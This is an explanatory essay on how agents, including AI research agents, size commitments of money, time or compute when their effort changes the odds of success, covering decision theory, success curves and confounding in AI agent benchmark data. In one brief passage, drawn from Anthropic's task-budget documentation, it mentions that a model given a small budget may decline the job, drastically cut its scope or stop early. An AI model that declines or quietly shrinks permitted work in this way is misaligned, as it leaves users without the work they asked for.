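# How autonomous agents should size commitments when their own effort changes the odds of success

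## The decision, its vocabulary and a worked example

Sizing a commitment means deciding how much money, time or computation to put into a task that may fail. A company funding a drug trial faces this decision, and so does a coast guard looking for a missing boat. In both cases, the amount committed changes the chance of success. Enrolling more patients makes a real effect easier to detect, and flying for more hours makes the crew more likely to spot the boat. The best-known rules for betting assume that the bettor cannot change the odds. An agent that applies those rules to a task it can influence will often commit the wrong amount.

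An "agent" here is anything that makes such a decision and acts on it, such as a person, a firm, or an AI system that works on a task for hours with little supervision. For example, an AI research agent might be given one open problem and a budget. It can try an approach, run code, check its own work and start over, and every hour costs money for computation. More computation makes a solution more likely but never guarantees one. The agent must decide whether to spend a hundred dollars on the problem or a hundred thousand.

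OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a very large decision of this sort, though people decided the amounts and AI agents did the work. On September 1, 2026, the company set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous questions in mathematics, and on some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents, working for about 50 hours, solved one of the easier problems, which concerned the flow of fluids without viscosity. OpenAI's researchers then judged that the matching question for viscous fluids, the Navier–Stokes problem, was the most promising Millennium problem, and they moved agents to it from the others. A group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write, and that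 providers bill for), out of about 300 billion across all the problems. OpenAI executives put the cost of solving it in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

Smaller decisions of the same kind are now routine. The top AI researchers run up as much as $23,000 a day in coding-agent charges, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Emberson found in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that OpenAI researchers' use of such agents has recently doubled about every month, valued at the prices outside customers pay.

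### A coin and a research problem

Haghani and Dewey (2017) describe a clear example of fixed odds in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. They gave 61 people, mostly finance and economics students and young professionals, $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin, and told them it came up heads 60% of the time. Players could stake any part of their balance on each flip, and they kept their final balance, up to a cap of $250.

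A player who bets $5 on heads wins $5 with probability 0.6 and loses $5 with probability 0.4, so the average gain is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = $1. Doubling the bet to $10 doubles the average gain to $2, but the coin still lands heads 60% of the time. A player who cared only about averages would bet the whole balance on heads at every flip. That would be foolish because of the risk of ruin, since a single tail would end the game. Eighteen of the 61 players bet everything on a single flip at some point, and 28% of all the players finished with almost nothing.

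The research problem differs from the coin in two respects. A winning bettor gets back the stake plus the winnings, whereas computation is gone whether or not the agent finds a proof. More important, computation changes the odds by allowing further attempts, any of which might succeed. The agent also has a reason to limit computation apart from avoiding ruin, because each further hour tends to add less to the chance of success than the hour before.

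Quite a few of Haghani and Dewey's players thought it wise to raise their bets after losses, which illustrates how easily people confuse betting on a coin with working on a problem. A larger bet can't make heads more likely on the next flip. In research, more effort after a failure does provide another chance to succeed, which may or may not be worth the effort. So "never raise your stake after a loss" is good advice for betting on a coin but not a useful general rule for work.

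*Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) considers a manager who bets on whether an employee will be promoted. If the employee works for her, she can decide the promotion herself. If the employee works for a colleague, she can only make recommendations, which might move the probability anywhere between one quarter and three quarters. In both cases, the bet doesn't change the probability itself, but it gives her a motive to take a separate action that does. Decision theorists call this moral hazard, a term from insurance, where a generous fire policy can make a householder careless with matches. A research agent's situation is simpler in one way, because its spending is itself the action that changes the odds. The agent is like someone who pays for a laboratory's experiments and so changes its results, rather than someone who buys shares in the laboratory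 and only bets on them.

### The vocabulary

*Effort*, written e, is the money, time, computation or attention an agent spends to make success more likely, all converted into a common unit. Anthropic's documentation page *Effort* uses the word more narrowly, for a setting with levels from "low" to "max" that controls how many tokens a Claude model spends responding to a request. That setting is one way to adjust e.

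A *commitment* is the amount of effort or money that the agent assigns to a task. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a direct counterpart for AI agents, in which the user gives the model a number of tokens for an entire task and the model sees a running countdown as it works. The budget is advisory, and the model may exceed it slightly to finish an action. But the size of the budget can affect the result before the model has used any tokens. Anthropic warns that a model given 20,000 tokens for a coding job of several hours may decline the job, drastically reduce its scope or stop early with a partial result.

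The *success curve*, p(e), gives the probability of success for each amount of effort. The coin's curve would be flat at 60%, but the curve for most work slopes upward. A success curve need not start at zero or reach one. For example, the curve for the manager who can only recommend runs from one quarter to three quarters.

*Expected value* is the average result over many repetitions of the same gamble, with each outcome weighted by its probability. A 30% chance of a prize worth 100 has an expected value of 30. Subtract the cost of the effort and what remains is the *net value* of the commitment, which is the number the agent wants to make large:

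net value = p(e) × V − e

where V is the value of the prize, in the same units as the cost.

A commitment is *up-front* if the agent spends all of it before learning whether it has succeeded, as when a laboratory launches a thousand computer runs overnight and reads the results in the morning. A commitment is *staged* if the agent spends it bit by bit and can stop after each result. OpenAI's project was staged, because the company decided where to put most of its agents only after it had learned something from the easier fluid problem.

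A *sunk cost* is past spending that no present choice can recover. When OpenAI moved agents away from the other Millennium problems, the tokens those agents had already used were a sunk cost. Past spending can still provide information about the task. *Escalation of commitment* means continuing or increasing investment in a failing course when the prospects no longer justify it. *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) describes decision makers who become "locked into" losing projects and keep putting money into them. An agent that spends more after a setback because the remaining chance of success is still worth the remaining cost is acting sensibly, not escalating, even if the project later fails.

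### A worked example

Suppose the research agent's problem carries a prize of V = 100 and each unit of effort costs 1. The units could be thousands of dollars. Suppose also that the success curve is

p(e) = 1 − exp(−e/25)

where exp is the exponential function. With no effort there is no chance of success. After that, roughly every 17 units of effort cut the chance of failure in half, so the chance of success climbs quickly at first and then creeps towards certainty. Another way to read the formula is that each unit of effort has the same chance of succeeding, about 3.9%, provided that none has succeeded so far.

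Search theory, the mathematics of looking for things, grew out of the US Navy's hunt for submarines in the Second World War, and its founders assumed exactly this type of curve. Hong (2026) still uses it in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, where 1 − exp(−y) is the chance of detecting a target after y units of effort in the place where it lies. The curve belongs to a family that search theorists call "regular": zero effort gives zero chance of detection, more effort always raises the chance, and each further unit raises it by less than the one before. The exponential form is a convenience, however. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, thought it fairly realistic for many military searches but found definite drawbacks in other uses.

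The example's exponential curve is a decent first approximation for some AI agents and a poor one for others. In *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026) gave four AI models 57 hard olympiad mathematics problems and up to eight blocks of 200,000 tokens per attempt. If every block has the same chance q of success, the probability of a proof within K blocks is 1 − (1 − q)^K, which is the exponential curve in discrete steps. This formula predicted the results of OpenAI's GPT models well. It did worse for Claude Opus 4.8, which kept gaining from extra computation after it had found a workable strategy.

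The table below gives the chance of success and the net value for five up-front commitments, rounded to one decimal place.

| Effort e | Chance of success p(e) | Expected prize, 100 × p(e) | Net value |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 33.0% | 33.0 | 23.0 |
| 25 | 63.2% | 63.2 | 38.2 |
| 35 | 75.3% | 75.3 | 40.3 |
| 60 | 90.9% | 90.9 | 30.9 |
| 100 | 98.2% | 98.2 | −1.8 |

The chance of success rises with each row. Net value rises to about 40, then falls, and is negative by the last row. The best commitment is close to 35, which leaves the agent with roughly a one in four chance of failure. On these numbers, making failure much less likely isn't worth the extra commitment.

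The example generously assumes that the agent knows the curve, cares only about the average result and has no rivals. The agent also commits its effort up front, which makes a large difference. Under the same curve, an agent that could use up to 100 units but stop as soon as it succeeded would use only about 25 on average, because it would usually finish early. The loss in the last row is for an agent that must use all 100 units even if it succeeds sooner.

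### Two ways of getting it wrong

The first basic error is to treat the odds as fixed. Suppose the agent looks through records of past attempts, all of which used 10 units of effort, and finds that a third succeeded. It takes 33% to be the difficulty of the problem, much as 60% is a property of the coin. To value spending 35 units, it subtracts 35 from an expected prize of 33 and gets −2. The true value is 40.3, because the extra effort raises the odds. If the odds really were fixed, the best plan would be to spend nothing and still have a one in three chance of the prize. That is plainly absurd, but the same mistake is much harder to see when the agent is choosing between 10 and 35.

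A record of high-effort attempts is no better a guide. If past agents spent 60 units each and succeeded 91% of the time, an agent that spends only 10 but still assumes a 91% chance of success will expect a net value of 81 and get 23 on average, because the 91% rate depended on spending 60.

It is easy to make this mistake with published success rates. For example, Udinmwen reported a figure from OpenAI that AI agents complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. That result is for particular agents with particular amounts of computation, so it is one point on a success curve (or an average of points on many curves). We can't tell from it what twice the computation would achieve. Hasan and colleagues point out that two systems with identical success rates may respond differently to additional computation.

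The second error is to treat success as only a matter of trying harder. An agent that makes this error looks at the chance of success and ignores how much it commits, so every row of the table looks better than the one above and it never has a reason to stop. Going from 60 units to 100 raises the chance of success by about 7 percentage points, which adds about 7 units to the expected reward but requires committing 40 more. An agent that commits 100 units has a 98% chance of breaking even, because success returns only the 100 units it committed, and a 2% chance of losing them all.

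Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 model has a setting that comes close to this second error. Anthropic says that at the "max" level of effort the model pursues capability without regard to token cost, and that it runs slower and costs more than at the level below, "often for only a small gain". The company advises keeping "max" for measuring what the model can do at its limit and for the rare task where time and tokens don't matter. Using "max" may well be right where V is enormous. If the prize were 10,000 instead of 100, the move from 60 units to 100 would be well worth making, since the same 7 percentage points would be worth more than 700. How much effort is too much depends on the prize as well as on the curve, so an agent can't judge it from its chance of success alone.

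To avoid both errors, an agent has to state the problem so that the odds depend on what it does, and then estimate the success curve. Next, it chooses how much to commit and adjusts that amount for risk, limited funds, forecasts that change the effort they predict, and rivals competing for the same prize. Midway through the work, it compares what it can still gain with what it would still have to commit, and it stops when a condition it set beforehand is met.

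## Stating the problem so that the odds may depend on the action

An agent that treats the odds as fixed has often already gone wrong in how it wrote the problem down. Most decision theory uses a three-part format that the statistician Leonard Savage set out in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). A *state* is a way the world might be, described fully enough to determine the result of every available action. A *consequence* is what the agent ends up with. An *act* assigns a consequence to each state. For a $5 bet on heads, the states are heads and tails, and the act assigns a gain of $5 to heads and a loss of $5 to tails.

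The agent gives each state s a probability P(s) and each consequence a *utility* u, a number for how much it wants that consequence. It then values an act f by its expected utility:

value of f = sum over all states s of P(s) × u(f(s))

Here, a state's probability is the same whichever act the agent is considering. This suits a coin toss, but it restricts what may count as a state. Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, gives three conditions: states should exclude one another, they should cover every possibility, and the decision maker's actions should not affect which of them occurs. Baccelli reports that because of the last condition, called *act-state independence*, decision theorists commonly hold that Savage's framework cannot represent an agent who can influence events.

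### An argument for never trying

Suppose the research agent from the worked example ignores the condition and uses "I solve the problem" and "I don't solve it" as its states. It can spend nothing or spend 35 units trying to win a prize of 100.

| Commitment | Agent succeeds | Agent fails |
|---|---:|---:|
| Spend nothing | 100 | 0 |
| Spend 35 | 65 | −35 |

Spending nothing is better by 35 in both columns. An act that does better in every state *dominates* the alternative, and Savage's formula ranks it higher whatever the probabilities are. So the agent concludes that it should never spend anything, because it will succeed or fail anyway and effort would be wasted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons the same way about whether to study for an exam.

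The numbers in the table are correct, but the argument relies on comparing them down each column, as if the agent could change its row and be sure of staying in the same column. On the example's success curve, an agent that spends nothing has no chance of landing in the top left cell. Dominance is a good reason for choosing an act only if the choice doesn't change the probabilities of the columns.

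### Giving each act its own probabilities

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey repaired the calculation by replacing P(s) with P(s | A), the probability of the state conditional on the act:

value of A = sum over all states s of P(s | A) × u(A, s)

For 35 units this gives 0.753 × 65 − 0.247 × 35 = 40.3, the same net value as in the worked example, and for no effort it gives zero. This also solves the student's problem, since passing is more probable given studying than given not studying.

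In a conditional probability, one event is evidence about another but need not influence it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is a reason to expect heads on the next toss, even though the first toss doesn't affect the second. Similarly, effort can be a sign of success without causing it.

Suppose agents can spend either 10 or 35 units on each of a large batch of problems. Half of the problems are promising. Agents solve 90% of the promising problems and 10% of the rest, whichever amount they spend. But they get absorbed in the promising problems, so they spend 35 units on 90% of those and on only 10% of the others. The records will show that 82% of long efforts succeed and 18% of short ones do, even though the extra 25 units made no difference.

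Suppose one of these agents can't tell whether its own problem is promising but knows that it shares the tendency. If it uses the recorded rates, Jeffrey's formula gives 82 − 35 = 47 for spending 35 units and 18 − 10 = 8 for spending 10, so the agent will choose the long effort. But the problem has even odds of being promising, and spending more can't change whether it is. The correct values are therefore 50 − 35 = 15 for spending 35 units and 50 − 10 = 40 for spending 10.

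*Causal decision theory* gets this right by changing the probability again. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, propose that a person should ask, for each act, what would happen if they performed it. Here, the probability that the agent would succeed if it spent 35 units is 50%. A more recent notation is P(s | do(A)), the probability of s when something *makes* A happen, cutting it off from its usual causes. Joyce, in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, calls an act like the long effort "auspicious", because it is a sign of good results, and an act like the short one "efficacious", because it helps cause them. Joyce reports a broad though not universal consensus that the causal theory is right where the two theories disagree.

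Defenders of Jeffrey's approach, which philosophers call *evidential decision theory*, have a good reply to cases of this type, but it works only if the agent can detect what influences its choice. *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend 2022) explains the reply with a gene that causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, in a world where smoking itself is harmless. A smoker with the gene would presumably notice the craving, which the literature calls a "tickle". Once the smoker has taken the craving into account, lighting up is no further evidence of cancer. Our agent might likewise notice that it feels drawn to the problem. If that attraction sets its usual effort, then its chance of success given the attraction is 82% whether it spends 10 units or 35, and Jeffrey's formula now favours 10 units by 72 to 47.

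The dispute is harder to settle in Newcomb's problem. An agent may take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a visible $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it foresaw that the agent would take only that box. Taking only the closed box is excellent evidence that it contains the $1 million, but taking both adds $1,000 whatever the predictor did. Critics of the causal theory point out that people who take one box end up with more money. Its defenders answer that the problem rewards irrationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that two people who think exactly alike face a problem with the same structure when they must choose separately whether to cooperate. Two copies of one AI model working separately on a shared project are in a similar position, since each copy's effort is evidence of the other's but doesn't cause it.

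Stating the causal theory through sentences of the form "if I did A, s would follow" also raises a technical difficulty. Once an agent has learned that it did A, its confidence in that sentence equals its confidence in s. Fusco argues in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* that, on assumptions both camps accept, this makes the causal probability equal to the evidential one. In the batch of problems, the agent's confidence would jump from 50% to 82% on learning that it had chosen the long effort. The advice to spend less still holds here, because the agent should then think that 10 units would have had the same 82% chance.

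These disputes matter less to an agent sizing an ordinary commitment than their fame suggests, because acts usually indicate good results by causing them, as Joyce says, and then both formulas give the same answer. The agent does need to read p(e) causally, as the chance of success *if it were to spend e*, not as the success rate of whoever happened to spend that much.

### The effort a task requires

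Another repair keeps Savage's formula and changes the states. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, observes that Savage's theory gives the right answers when the acts have no causal influence on the states. David Lewis's version of causal decision theory uses such states, each a complete account of how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does.

For the research problem, a single unknown number can serve as such an account. Let T be the effort that the problem requires. The agent succeeds if it spends at least T and fails otherwise, so

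p(e) = P(T ≤ e)

T stays the same however much the agent spends, so spending more only changes whether the agent has spent enough. The example's curve, 1 − exp(−e/25), means that T has an exponential distribution with an average of 25 units. The next table divides the possible values of T into four ranges and gives the rounded probability and the agent's net gain for each.

| Commitment | T up to 10 (33.0%) | T from 10 to 35 (42.4%) | T from 35 to 60 (15.6%) | T above 60 (9.1%) | Expected net value |
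|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 90 | −10 | −10 | −10 | 23.0 |
| 35 | 65 | 65 | −35 | −35 | 40.3 |
| 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 | −60 | 30.9 |

No row dominates another any more. Compared with spending 10 units, the extra 25 in the third row are wasted if the problem is easy (T up to 10) or too hard (T above 35). In the remaining 42.4% of cases, they turn a loss of 10 into a gain of 65. Averaged over all four ranges, they add 17.4 to the net value.

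T can describe other success curves too. If no amount of effort would solve the problem, T is infinite, and the possibility of this makes the curve level off below 100%. If the prize might arrive without any effort, T may be zero. For the manager who can move the probability of a colleague's decision between one quarter and three quarters, there is a one in four chance that T is zero and a one in four chance that it is infinite. T will also be useful later, because an agent that has failed after 10 units of effort has learned that T is more than 10.

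The repair's first condition is that more effort never hurts. In the most general way of building states, which Schipper describes, each state lists the consequence of every action. With three possible commitments and two results, success or failure, that makes eight states. A single T covers only four of them, since it rules out a problem that 10 units would solve and 35 would not. Describing an agent that finds the right answer early and then abandons it requires the eight-state list.

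There must also be a fact about what each effort would have achieved. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises this as a problem for Gibbard and Harper's approach, because it may be neither true nor false that an untossed coin would have landed heads if tossed. Similarly, two runs of an AI agent on the same problem with the same budget can end differently if the model generates text partly at random. Skyrms's version of the causal theory avoids the difficulty. The state can be how hard the problem is, which the agent can't influence, and the chance of success can depend on both hardness and effort. Averaging that chance over hardness gives p(e) again, so the best up-front commitment is the same, and T is then only a convenience for calculation.

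But Lewis's formula works only if the agent chooses suitable states. If the states are "I succeed" and "I fail", the argument for never trying applies again, whereas Jeffrey's formula gives 40.3 with either description. Joyce calls this weakness of the causal theories *partition dependence* and thinks it makes them hard to apply to real decisions.

Savage's full theory also requires preferences over every possible pairing of states with consequences, including impossible ones, such as winning the prize with 10 units on a problem that requires 50. In Schipper's smallest example, with two actions and two consequences, 12 of the 16 acts are incoherent in this way. Robert Aumann complained to Savage in 1971 about acts like "You get sunshine if it rains, and rain otherwise", but Savage was "prepared to live with them until something better comes along". An agent that already has probabilities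 for T can ignore such acts, but they are a more serious problem for an observer who hopes to discover an agent's probabilities by offering it choices.

### Reading an agent's beliefs from its choices

A main purpose of Savage's theory was to let an observer infer a person's beliefs from their choices. If the choices obey certain axioms, some combination of probabilities and utilities reproduces them, and the observer can take the probabilities to be the person's beliefs. If this inference works, someone supervising an autonomous agent could use it to tell whether the agent keeps spending because it thinks effort will help or for some other reason.

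The manager's influence complicates the exercise. Suppose she cares only about average winnings, and her recommendations, which can move the chance of promotion between 25% and 75%, cost her nothing. A bet that pays $100 if the promotion happens is worth $75 to her, because she will recommend the employee. A bet that pays $100 if it doesn't happen is also worth $75, because she will recommend against the employee. An observer who treated these prices as probabilities would conclude that she thinks each outcome is 75% likely.

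In *Espérance morale avec risque moral* (1987), the economist Jacques Drèze gives axioms for this behaviour. His decision maker chooses a bet together with a hidden strategy that may influence events. Suppose a fair coin decides which of the two bets the manager holds. She expects $75 if the coin is tossed before the promotion is settled, because she then knows her bet in time to act on it, and $50 if it is tossed afterwards. An earlier axiom required her to be indifferent to the timing of the toss, but Drèze requires only that she never strictly prefers the later one. From this and the other standard axioms, he derives a set of probability distributions, one of which the agent in effect selects to suit each bet.

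Baccelli reaches the same formula inside Savage's own framework, without the ready-made odds that Drèze's coin supplies:

v(f) = the maximum, over all π in Π, of the expected utility of f under π

Here Π is the set of probability distributions that the agent can bring about. The formula values each bet by the best distribution in Π, whereas *max-min expected utility*, a well-known model of caution, uses the worst. A max-min agent with the manager's range would value each bet at $25 and would swap either for a certain $50, which is an even mixture of the two. The manager would refuse the swap, because hedging removes the benefit she could get from influencing events. Baccelli takes existing axioms for max-min and reverses the one about liking hedges, and the resulting axioms describe the manager exactly.

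Baccelli's first conclusion is that Savage's framework of states, acts and consequences can describe some agents who influence events, even though these agents break one of the axioms of Savage's expected utility theory. This conclusion is about describing choices from outside, and it doesn't fix the argument for never trying.

It also depends on influence being free. Baccelli gives an example in which a manager controls a promotion, but making it certain costs her 20. If she is offered 100 if the promotion happens, she ensures it does and nets 80, so she prefers this to a bet that pays 100 on an unrelated event with a 50% chance. Now let both bets pay 50 if the event happens and 40 if it doesn't. Ensuring the promotion would net only 30, so she would let it fail and collect 40, and she prefers the bet on the unrelated event, which is worth 45 on average. To an observer, she seems to find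 the promotion likelier than the other event when the stakes are high and less likely when they are low. The research agent is in the same position, because effort uses resources and a small prize may not justify using them.

Edi Karni's theory comes closest to that agent. In Karni (2008), *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, the observer sees the actions, which include time and effort, as well as the bets. What Karni calls "effects" replace states, and the agent's actions may alter their probabilities. Leaving aside any information that arrives before the choice, the agent values an action a with a bet b at

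sum over all effects θ of π(θ | a) × u(b(θ), θ) + v(a)

where v(a) is the direct benefit or burden of the action. If the effects are success and failure, the bet pays V for success and nothing for failure, and v(a) is minus the effort, this becomes p(e) × V − e, the net value from the worked example. Karni separates the cost of effort from its influence by means of *constant utility bets*, whose payoffs leave the agent equally well off whatever happens. An agent holding such a bet has no reason to care whether it succeeds, so its choice of effort reveals only what effort costs it.

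| Theory | Does the observer see the actions? | May actions differ in cost to the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Drèze | No | No |
| Baccelli | No | No |
| Karni | Yes | Yes |

Adding a separate term for time and trouble is reasonable. Money is harder to treat separately, because spending it leaves the agent poorer and may change its attitude to risk. *Bayesian decision theory with action-dependent probabilities and risk attitudes* (Karni, 2013) extends the theory to cover this interaction. The research agent in the example cares only about averages, so the simpler version is enough.

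Drèze and Karni both suggested that an agent's influence over the odds helps an observer to recover its beliefs. Recovery is difficult because money may be worth more to the agent in some states than in others, and bets reveal only probability multiplied by utility. Baccelli's second conclusion is that influence alone does not remove this difficulty. In his counterexample, the agent can shift the probability of each of three states, but the first and third always remain equally likely. A different agent, who always finds the third state three times as likely as the first, would make identical bets if money were worth three times as much to it in the first state as in the third, so no series of bets can distinguish the two. Baccelli adds that even a successful recovery would yield only what the agent believes given each way it might act, which mixes its view of the world with its view of its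 own powers.

If changing the odds takes effort, an agent's choices may not reveal whether it believes it is changing them. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, considers a bet that pays 49, 25 or 1 in three states. One agent believes the odds are fixed at 20%, 60% and 20%. It values any bet at its average payoff, which here is 25. A second agent believes its effort shifts the odds to about 34%, 49% and 17%. Its utility function, the square root of the payoff, can be read as including the burden of that effort, and it also values the bet at exactly 25. Baccelli shows that two such agents can value every bet identically.

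An operator who sees only which tasks an AI agent accepts, and at what price, is in that observer's position. If the operator also records how much effort the agent spends as the prize varies, they have the kind of data that Karni's theory uses, though the theory also requires the agent's choices to satisfy its axioms. Such data can reveal the success curve the agent believes in, which may not be the true one.

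## Estimating how success responds to effort

To find the true curve relating effort to success, an agent needs some idea of what produces it. The agent also needs data in which effort wasn't adjusted in response to how the task was going. Most published figures on AI agents don't come from such data.

### What gives a curve its shape

The *hazard rate* is the chance that the next unit of effort brings success, given that none has come so far. In the worked example it is constant, at about 3.9% per unit. It is also constant for an agent that makes k independent attempts at one problem, each with the same chance q of success, which gives the retry curve from the first section, p = 1 − (1 − q)^k. This curve flattens as k grows only because the agent has probably succeeded by then. If it hasn't, its next attempt still has chance q of success.

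Many tasks require several steps to succeed in sequence. Suppose a task has three stages, each with a constant hazard rate and each taking 8.3 units of effort on average. The whole task still takes an average of 25 units, as in the worked example, but a small commitment now has almost no chance of success. The table compares this task with the original one and with a task that always takes 25 units.

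| Effort | One stage | Three stages | Exactly 25 units |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 18% | 2% | 0% |
| 10 | 33% | 12% | 0% |
| 25 | 63% | 58% | 100% |
| 35 | 75% | 79% | 100% |
| 60 | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The three-stage curve is S-shaped. It starts nearly flat, is steepest at about 17 units and then levels off. Using more, shorter stages makes the climb steeper, until the curve is close to the hard threshold in the last column.

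AI agents show something like each of these shapes. In *Odysseys* (2026), a test of long tasks on the web, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.5% of tasks perfectly within 100 steps and 76.5% within 200. Steps 181 to 200 added 9.5 percentage points, compared with 6 for steps 101 to 120, so the curve had not begun to flatten. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) describes something closer to a threshold. With 115,000 output tokens, one model passed 1 of 48 runs that involved building a simulation, because it used up the budget before writing anything. With 230,000 it passed 32 of 62, which extrapolating from the smaller budget would not have predicted.

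Curves can also level off far below 100%. *SWE-Shift* (2026) tested coding agents whose workspace changed as they worked. Up to 4 million tokens, each doubling of the budget added 0.8 to 2.7 points to their scores. Going from 4 million to 16 million added less than 0.3 points, and the scores stayed between 7% and 12%. More effort may even hurt. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports success rising from 24.3% to 32.5% as the thinking budget grew, then dropping to about 26% when the budget doubled again.

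An agent can also spend the same effort in different ways, and each has its own success curve. On the task of speeding up AI software, *Infrathon* (2026) compared one long run with the best of two or four shorter runs that used the same total computing time. The long run did better in 9 of 12 comparisons, including all four on whole systems, but the best of four short runs did slightly better on small components. An agent should therefore not use a curve estimated from retries to predict what happens if it continues a single run.

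### Why pooled curves flatten early

An agent rarely knows q for a particular problem. It usually has a record of many problems, and pooling them changes the shape of the curve. Suppose half the problems in a batch are easy, with a 50% chance of success per attempt, and half are hard, with a 2% chance. The first attempt succeeds 26% of the time overall. The last column below shows what an agent would forecast if it assumed that every problem had a 26% chance of success per attempt.

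| Attempts | Easy | Hard | Pooled | Forecast using q = 26% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50.0% | 2.0% | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 4.0% | 39.5% | 45.2% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 7.8% | 50.8% | 70.0% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 14.9% | 57.3% | 91.0% |
| 16 | 100.0% | 27.6% | 63.8% | 99.2% |

Easy problems tend to be solved early, so a problem that is still unsolved after four attempts has a 94% chance of being hard. By then the hazard rate (the chance that the next attempt succeeds) has fallen from 26% to 5%, even though no individual problem has become harder. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar et al., 2026) likewise treats a language model's repeated failure as evidence that the problem is hard.

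*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports both patterns in small language models working on 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average failure rate across problems fell much more slowly, following a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the power law appears when enough problems have a success chance close to zero. For example, if the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), so it takes 99 attempts to reach 1%. If every problem had a 50% chance of success, seven attempts would be enough.

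In *CWE-bench* (2026), a set of 250 security repairs, GPT-6 Astra passed 138 tasks on all four attempts and had mixed results on 44, so its success rate per attempt was at least 59.6%. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved at least 97% of them within four attempts, but it solved 72.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 had a similar success rate per attempt, but it had mixed results on 66 tasks and solved 79.2% within four attempts. A user could not have predicted from the success rates on one attempt which of the two gains more from retries.

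It is difficult to tell a very hard problem from an impossible one after only a few attempts. An agent with a 31% chance of success per attempt will still fail eight times in a row about one time in twenty. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight of its runs. Two modified versions then made 664 more runs at those 83 tasks, and 10 of those runs succeeded, so bad luck explains few of the original failures.

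Schaeffer and colleagues suggest a way to estimate a retry curve with little compute. They fit a distribution to the success probabilities of individual problems and calculate the curve from it, rather than fitting a line to the average success rates. Problems with no successes still contribute to the fit, because their number shows how much of the distribution lies near zero. On synthetic data with a known power-law exponent, this reduced the relative error in the estimated exponent about tenfold. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly uses a fitted distribution to extrapolate to large numbers of attempts.

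### When hard tasks attract more effort

Ordinary records can make effort look harmful because hard tasks take longer and also fail more often. Difficulty is a *confounder*, something that influences both the effort and the result. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) found that a coding agent used an average of 698,000 tokens on tasks it failed and 259,000 on tasks it solved. These averages don't show that the agent should have used fewer tokens on the tasks it failed.

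Suppose that spending 30 units of effort instead of 10 raises success from 80% to 90% on easy tasks and from 10% to 30% on hard ones. There are 100 tasks of each type. Agents spend 10 units on 90 of the easy tasks and 30 on the other 10, and they do the reverse for the hard tasks. The short runs solve 72 easy tasks and 1 hard one, or 73%. The long runs solve 9 easy tasks and 27 hard ones, or 36%. More effort appears to cut the success rate in half, yet giving every task 30 units instead of 10 would raise the overall success rate from 45% to 60%. The last section's batch of promising problems had the opposite bias, which made useless effort look valuable.

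One remedy is to compare runs at the same task. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, used records of 19 coding agents attempting the same 500 tasks. They found the familiar result that longer runs fail more often when they compared each agent's successes with its own failures, but longer runs succeeded more often when they compared runs on the same task. Those runs came from different agents, so perhaps the better agents were simply more thorough. Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Marathon*, also compared runs within each task, on much longer projects, and found that runs using more tokens did worse. The fifth of runs with the lowest token use passed 11.3% of the time, and the highest fifth passed 8.3%. They also pooled different agents, some of which use far more tokens than others running the same model.

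Even with the task and agent fixed, comparing runs can give a biased estimate of how effort affects success, because the agent decides when to stop based on how the work is going. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on 500 software problems. Accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next cheapest, then levelled off. The most expensive runs contained many repeated views and edits of the same files, which suggests that some were long because the agent was stuck. The bias can also make effort look more useful than it is. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that runs with the same agent and model scored higher when they used more of their computing budget (a rank correlation of 0.55), but noted that an agent may keep going because its search is going well.

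The cleanest remedy is for someone other than the agent to set the budget, either at random or by running every task at every budget level. Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, did this with small program repairs. On one set, budgets sized for one, two and four attempts gave success rates of 63.0%, 70.8% and 82.4%. Independent attempts at equally hard tasks would have given 63%, 86% and 98%, so this curve also flattens early, though the attempts weren't independent and later ones used more tokens. On a larger set, imposing a budget of about two attempts cut success from 73.5% to 53.5% and tokens per solved task from 13,720 to 1,179. One model's curve is a poor guide to another's, since a weaker model solved 11.1% of runs without a cap and none under any cap.

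Telling the main model about its budget made no useful difference. The announcement raised success by 4.4 points over a silent cap, but an irrelevant sentence of similar length raised it by 7.2 points. Without that control, the 4.4-point gain might have looked like an effect of the budget information.

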